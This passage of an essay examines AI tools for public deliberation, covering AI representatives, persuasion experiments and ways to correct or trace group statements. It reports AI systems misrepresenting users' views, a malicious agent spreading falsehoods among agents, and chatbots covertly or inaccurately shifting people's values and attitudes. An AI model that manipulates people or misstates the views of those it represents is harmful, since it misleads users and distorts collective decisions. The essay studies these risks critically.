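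The site had collected 2,404 opinions when Low and colleagues analysed it. They measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means nearly the same content. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase, although nearly all the agents had plenty of notes about their users. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views. Still, the most likely explanation is that when an agent lacks information about its user's views on a topic, it writes what the language model would say for any user. A hundred such opinions would look like broad agreement among users who had never considered the question.

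Users could catch these errors but rarely do. Of the 91 people whose agents on Habermolt had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. When someone does, the site can't distinguish between an agent that misrepresented its user and a user who changed their mind. Only a misrepresentation calls for correcting the agent's earlier opinions too, but the site leaves them unchanged in either case.

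Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten deliberations. The site's own method produced the most representative statements, but they were vague, scoring about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Asking a language model to read all the opinions and be specific raised that score to between 3 and 4, but one of the two judges rated those statements much less representative. Both judges were language models, so the comparison doesn't show which statements the users would have recognised as theirs.

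### Pluralistic agents

The best evidence on how people feel about AI representatives comes from Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In their experiment, 746 Americans helped to divide budgets among four priorities in AI safety. Each person went through three processes in random order:

- In a direct discussion, they debated the budget themselves with four AI agents that played other people.
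- With a *pluralistic agent*, an AI representative interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed them and wrote the budget without any discussion.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for the direct discussion, 6.9 for the pluralistic agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% figure matches the questionnaire people filled in after each process. The agents closed about 58% of the satisfaction gap in the side-by-side comparison at the end of the study, and about 40% in the ratings people gave during the discussions.

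Most participants still preferred to take part themselves. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. So people may value taking part for its own sake, and an agent can't give them that, however well it predicts what they would say. But the direct discussion included no other humans, and when the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among people, opinions split evenly.

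Taking part also changed what people wanted. Participants' own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after their agent had spoken for them. Each agent based its arguments on its user's interview, so it defended the view the user held beforehand, even if the user would have dropped that view after hearing the arguments.

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 5,947 discussions in which language models also played the people whom the agents represented. They measured a person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one the person wanted:

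Match = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

If someone wants to split the money among four priorities as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives 25 to each, the differences add up to 40 and the match is 80.

People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped, as did having an agent based on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the other four models. Telling an agent to be more logical or more emotional made no significant difference. The formal rules treated agents equally by giving each one message per round, but someone who knew how to instruct an agent could still gain an advantage. In Fishkin's terms, this improves participation but somewhat reduces equality. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation.

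In an earlier version of the system, agents wrote policies in ordinary prose and reached agreement at the earliest possible moment in all 1,000 discussions. The researchers sensibly switched to budgets because money for one priority has to come from another. The early results suggest that quick agreement among agents on a written statement is poor evidence that the people they represent agree.

### Agora

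*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted preferences for teaching. Its software draws on voice interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and hiring local or foreign workers. A student drafts a policy, a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it, and the student can hear clips of the interviewees' reasons before trying again. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear the reasons reported a better understanding of other perspectives than those who saw only the predicted support.

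The predictions agreed with the interviewees' stated votes 82% of the time, which leaves about 16 of the 90 wrong. That many errors could reverse the predicted result of a close vote. If 50 interviewees support a policy and the model misclassifies 11 of them, along with 5 of the opponents, it will predict 44 supporters and a defeat. Ravi and colleagues checked the predictions against votes on two original policies, not on the students' redrafts, so when a new wording raises predicted support, the students can't tell whether it would have persuaded the interviewees or only changed the model's estimate. Agora's creators present it as preparation for deliberation, and the predictions are good enough for that.

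### Reworded questions and corrected facts

The 100 citizens in the treatment example, ten of whom wrongly thought the supply was unlimited, make it easier to compare the tools. As designed, the tools would treat them like this:

| Tool | The 30 who change with the wording | The 10 with a false belief | The 14 who are spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Uses their answer to one wording | Uses the belief, though another member's critique may challenge it | Counts their opinions, though a statement meant for everyone may omit them |
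| Polis | Can collect their votes on both wordings | Counts their votes, though anyone can submit a statement with the right facts | Counts their votes unless a moderator rejects the statement |
| Generative social choice | Uses their answer to one wording | Represents their view if enough people share it | Represents their view if enough people share it |
| AI representatives | Rely on what they said in an interview | Repeat the belief until the user corrects it | Argue for keeping the treatment at home |

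No published study appears to have tested any of these tools by rewording the question or correcting participants' facts and then checking whether the collective result changed, but some related evidence exists about the language models they use. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that models gave different advice on high-stakes decisions when the same probabilities were presented as losses instead of gains. The effect was just as large in conversational versions of the scenarios, and it exceeded the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which uses the opinions of 3,000 people on ten questions, reports that AI summaries can under-represent minorities and depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions.

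False information may be hard to remove once it enters a deliberation. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) studied discussions among AI agents in which a malicious agent introduced a falsehood. When the falsehood appeared early, only 12.6% of final conclusions were free of it. Human participants might do better, since some would know the facts, but we can't assume that anyone will correct falsehoods in a process that relies on AI representatives.

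A good test of wording would separate its effect on the software from its effect on the participants. If people who read "giving away part of our supply" write more hostile opinions than people who read "sharing", and the group statement is more hostile too, the wording has influenced the people and the software has reported their opinions accurately. To test the software alone, researchers could keep the written opinions fixed and change only the wording of the question given to the software. To test corrections, they could wait for the first group statement, tell a random half of the groups that the supply is limited, and see whether the false belief still affects the revised statement. The correction test needs new participants, but the wording test could start now because Google DeepMind has published the questions and data from its Habermas Machine experiments.

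## Who may correct a preference, and when correction becomes influence

When participants learn from a tool that the supply of the life-extending treatment is limited, some of them will change their votes, which is why the organisers want them to know. But a conversation about the supply can also change what people care about. A participant who hears how long patients at home would wait may come to care more about those patients. If the organisers ask her afterwards whether the change was for the better, she will probably say yes, because she will judge it by her new priorities.

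*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how chatbots can weaken people's control over their own judgments. Under its rubric, a change of values is not a distortion if the person had misunderstood the facts and adjusted once corrected, or if the chatbot only helped them put into words what they already valued. The first condition clearly covers the ten people who voted for sharing because they thought the supply was unlimited. The participant moved by the waiting times is harder to classify, since everything she heard was true.

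### Which version of a person should judge?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a formal model of people whom an AI system can change. It gives every action a score

R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the present situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the resulting situation, and θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the system's actions can change θ, the person can score the same action differently at different times, and someone has to decide which score to use.

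Their simplest case is Bob, whose video feed can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the start, Bob gives a day of conspiracy videos a score of −100. Watching them turns him into a believer, and a believer gives them +100. If an ordinary day counts as 0, three days of conspiracy videos come out like this:

| Whose preferences count | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
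| Bob's at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob's on each day | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Bob's at the end | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 |

A system that uses Bob's final preferences will convert him, even if it has only one day. A system that uses his preferences on each day will also convert him if it looks at least three days ahead, because the good days that follow outweigh the bad first day. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use both standards without meaning to. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using day-by-day preferences. Training a chatbot on people's ratings comes close to using final ones, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone has already influenced them.

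Bob's preferences at the start seem safer to use, and here they give the answer most people would want, but only because the system learned them before he became a believer. If it had learned them afterward, it would keep showing him the videos and try to win him back if he lost interest. In another case, adapted from Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that uses his preferences at the start will push him into poetry and keep him there.

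The same scores could also describe a boy who hates piano practice but would love it after a few lessons. Most people would welcome that influence, so perhaps a system shouldn't always leave people's preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the scores alone may not reveal which kind of case it is.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, and each either rewards some unwelcome influence or rules out too much. The most cautious lets a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would think the result at least as good as having no system. This resembles P*, which never overrules a choice, and it has the same drawback. Bob the sceptic and Bob the believer disagree, so the system cannot act, and for the same reason it cannot teach the boy the piano. Another standard, like coherent extrapolated volition, treats one state of mind as correct and ignores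 the rest, but someone has to make a moral judgment to choose it.

Two years later, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses a similar model but proposes governing how preferences change instead of choosing which ones to satisfy. For example, people should be able to endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should be based on evidence and free of manipulation. This describes the goal better, but Bob the believer may well endorse his new views on reflection. The protection therefore comes mostly from the conditions about evidence and manipulation, which somebody has to apply.

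Kanwal and Tran also think that asking people what they want is itself an intervention, so inaction cannot serve as a neutral baseline for a consultation tool.

### Caring about what one will come to want

Bob's case leaves out people's concern about what sort of person they become. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve uses *limited preferences* to mean a person's ranking of situations with their tastes and values held fixed. *Extended preferences* also cover which tastes and values to have. A committed artist wants both to succeed as an artist and to go on loving art. Voorhoeve argues that someone with no wishes about which tastes and values to have could not be devoted to a cause or a friend.

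His example is Paul, a struggling artist. On a scale where 0 is the worst life open to him and 1 is the best, Paul gives his present life 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's tastes only 0.3. But if he became that banker, he would give the same life a 1.

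If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker is an improvement, from 0.8 to 1. That ignores his present wish to remain an artist, and it makes acquiring easily satisfied tastes look like a benefit. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, becoming a banker is a loss, from 0.8 to 0.3. But once he is a contented banker, the same method implies that turning him back into an artist would benefit him. Averaging his preferences over time doesn't help much. After thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for Paul even if he saw no value in them.

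More information would not settle this, because Voorhoeve assumes that Paul is fully informed and reasons well throughout. Nobody has coerced him, and he isn't adapting to a lack of options. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and the means to keep or develop the values they want.

Consultation software could respect that last item. A believer may be happy to learn how a life-extending treatment works but not want a chatbot to try to influence her faith, and the organisers could ask her about this beforehand. Moral opinions differ from Paul's love of art because most people who hold a moral view would want to give it up if it were wrong. They therefore have less reason to object to changing their minds than to being tricked or worn down.

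### An experiment with AI-guided reflection

A tool could try to avoid influencing people by asking questions and leaving the answers to them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short primer on one policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave an initial opinion. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote about similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text.

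Discussion quality was 0.31 standard deviations higher after the chatbot than after the video, and 0.27 higher than after writing alone. The gap with the video means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. That gap was 0.38 in groups whose members had started on opposite sides, while groups without opposing views scored about the same in all three conditions.

A language model, Gemma 4, scored the messages using an index that rewards reasons, respect and attempts to build agreement. Gemma 4 also ran the chatbot, so it may have favoured a style that participants picked up from it. Li and colleagues reduced this concern by comparing its scores with those of another model and checking a sample of 108 messages by hand. A bigger limitation is that a group can argue respectably for a mistaken conclusion. Li and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding,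 but did not test whether participants' opinions rested on accurate beliefs or would survive a change of wording, so the experiment provides no evidence that anyone's preferences improved.

It does show that people's preferences changed. During the seven minutes, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The last figure shows that many people will give a different answer the second time whatever happens in between.

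By the end of the discussion, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount, roughly three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone, and they decline to call the changes good or bad. Their reading is plausible because the chatbot seems mainly to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. But if a consultation ends with the chatbot, the others have no later discussion in which to catch up.

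### How far conversation can move opinions

A chatbot told to stay neutral can still shift people's preferences. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend a decision or promote any values, while a control group read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot users gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. A consultation that collected votes right after such a conversation would count the shift as part of people's considered views.

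The effects can last longer when developers want a model to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models instructed to change people's minds on political issues. The leading commercial models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, in conversations averaging nine minutes. For GPT-4o, one of these models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. These were the best models of May 2025, so the figures may understate what current ones can do.

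The most persuasive strategy was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This is a problem for correcting preferences by informing people, because a participant may be unable to tell a careful briefing from a slanted one that contains just as many facts.

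People may not notice the influence either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their judgments. When it argued for a stricter view, the average rating of how wrong an act was rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. The sample is small. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

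Help with writing can have a similar effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which an assistant suggested slanted text to 2,582 people as they wrote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics. Participants' attitudes later leaned the same way as the suggestions. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, most participants were unaware of the influence, and warning them did not reduce it.

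Opinion surveys can also miss some of a conversation's effects. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had discussed a neutral topic with an AI. The size of a persuasive approach's effect on attitudes did not predict the size of its effect on behaviour.

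### When the analyst corrects

Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people with the power to "correct" human feedback could abuse it to remove views they find inconvenient. They cite no case of this, but the treatment example shows how easily it could happen. Organisers on either side can give respectable reasons for how much they correct. Those who oppose sharing can correct only the facts and report a majority against it, while those who favour sharing can also exclude the spiteful votes and report a majority for it.

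The risk that correction becomes influence is greatest when an analyst, or software the analyst designed, decides alone which answers to adjust. But this arrangement requires nothing more from participants, applies the same rules to everyone, and protects people from errors they would never notice. It works best when there is an outside standard, such as a limited supply that anyone can check.

Correction fails when the analyst treats a disagreement about values as a mistake. Conitzer and colleagues also ask whether the "true" values that corrections are meant to recover correspond to anything real, and whether correcting could discard valuable information. A participant whose yes was changed to a no may never find out, and one bad rule can change thousands of answers at once. Bernheim recommends calculating the result with and without the suspect choices. This shows how much the corrections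 matter, but the analyst still decides which choices are suspect.

### When the participant confirms each correction

A tool can instead show each proposed correction to the person concerned and change the answer only if they agree. This protects people's authority over their own views. It also uses what only the participant can know, such as whether "giving away part of our supply" put her off because of its tone or because it reminded her of a drawback she had overlooked. In their 2026 assessment of AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues suggest something similar for groups, where participants could challenge each other's factual claims in a side discussion and an AI could help them find sources or combine their objections into a dissenting note.

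The obvious weakness is that people seldom check the opinions their agents write, as happened on Habermolt. Low and colleagues propose that anyone who does revise one should say whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their mind, which would at least distinguish the two kinds of revision.

People's agreement that they were corrected is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bob the believer will confirm that the videos corrected his views, so asking people only afterwards amounts to using their final preferences. A tool could keep the original answer, ask people in advance what kinds of change they would accept, and ask for confirmation a few days later. The delay would give a temporary shift, like the one Rahman and colleagues found, time to fade, but it would not undo the more durable effects of deliberate persuasion. Leaving the discussion to an AI representative does not avoid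 the problem, since people's wishes also shifted after pluralistic agents had argued on their behalf.

A text that someone has approved may still give others the wrong idea of what that person thinks. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 writers edited an AI-generated paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Readers then judged these paragraphs and ones the writers had composed themselves, without knowing which came from AI. Organisers could run the same comparison on a sample of confirmed corrections.

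### When a chosen body sets the rules

An elected or randomly chosen body could decide, before any votes come in, which beliefs to check, what information to provide and which preferences to exclude. Organisers then couldn't compare the possible counts and pick the most convenient one. Conitzer and colleagues discuss several ways to choose who gives feedback on AI systems, and the same methods could be used to choose this body. Organisers could draw a representative sample, as for a citizens' assembly, or hold an election that gives each group seats in proportion to its support. People could also give their vote to a delegate, who could pass it on to someone else.

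If the body's members are chosen at random, lobbyists can't campaign to get their allies onto it, but the members depend heavily on whoever briefs them and can't be voted out. Elected members answer to voters but may write rules that favour their own side. In either case, a majority could classify a minority's objections as misinformation.

General rules also need interpretation. Suppose the rules require organisers to correct factual errors, and a participant opposes the treatment because she thinks a life of five hundred years would be tedious. Someone has to decide whether her belief is a prediction that evidence could correct or a judgment about what makes life worth living.

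### Publishing both results

Organisers could also publish the uncorrected result beside the corrected one, with a reason for each kind of change. Deliberative polls come close to this, since they record opinions before and after discussion. In the treatment example, readers would see that sharing won on one wording and lost once people knew the facts, and they could ask what happened in between. Inconvenient views would stay on the record even if the organisers thought they should not count.

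Publishing both results does not produce a decision, however. A government can quote whichever figure suits it, and the losing side can insist that the other figure is the real one. The uncorrected result also reflects influence, because somebody chose the wording. Revel and Pénigaud argue that AI-generated pictures of public opinion should work like a compass, helping a society see possible directions without binding it to one. Publishing both results suits that purpose well. Before a binding vote, the organisers would have to announce which count decides.

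These arrangements work better together than separately. A chosen body could set the rules, the tool could put each factual correction to the participant, and the organisers could publish both counts. It would then be hard for anyone to remove inconvenient views in secret. But the process would be slow and could still miss influence that the participants had not noticed.

### Summaries that people can trace and challenge

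Votes are easy to compare before and after a correction. A group statement is harder to check, because an AI mediator may have blended hundreds of opinions into a few sentences. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a system that would let participants see where each part came from and object to it:

1. The system links each clause of a draft to the contributions it most resembles.
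2. It tests each link by rewriting the draft without those contributions. If the clause comes back unchanged, they probably weren't its source.
3. A participant who thinks a clause misrepresents them can challenge it, and the system offers two or three other wordings.
4. A random group of participants reviews the draft, and everyone votes on the revised version.

In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 people in a discussion of city transport want vehicles that wheelchair users can board, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects and selects a better wording. Each participant can normally make three challenges per round, and members of under-represented groups get more:

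Challenges = 3 + 2 × (1 − p)

Here p is the group's share of all participants. For the 12, p is 0.06, which gives each of them 4.88 challenges.

This would give minorities a much better chance to correct a summary than Habermolt's weekly email does, but Zaghouani has not built or tested the system. The paper lists several dangers. People with more time and better digital skills may make most of the challenges. Participants may be less frank if others can trace a clause back to them. An institution could also display the links but ignore the objections, creating an appearance of consent.

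Another limit is that the links go back only to what participants wrote. If a slanted briefing had persuaded the 12 to drop their demand before the discussion began, the draft would leave it out, and every clause would still trace back to a human contribution. To detect that, the organisers would need a copy of the briefing and a record of each person's opinion before it.
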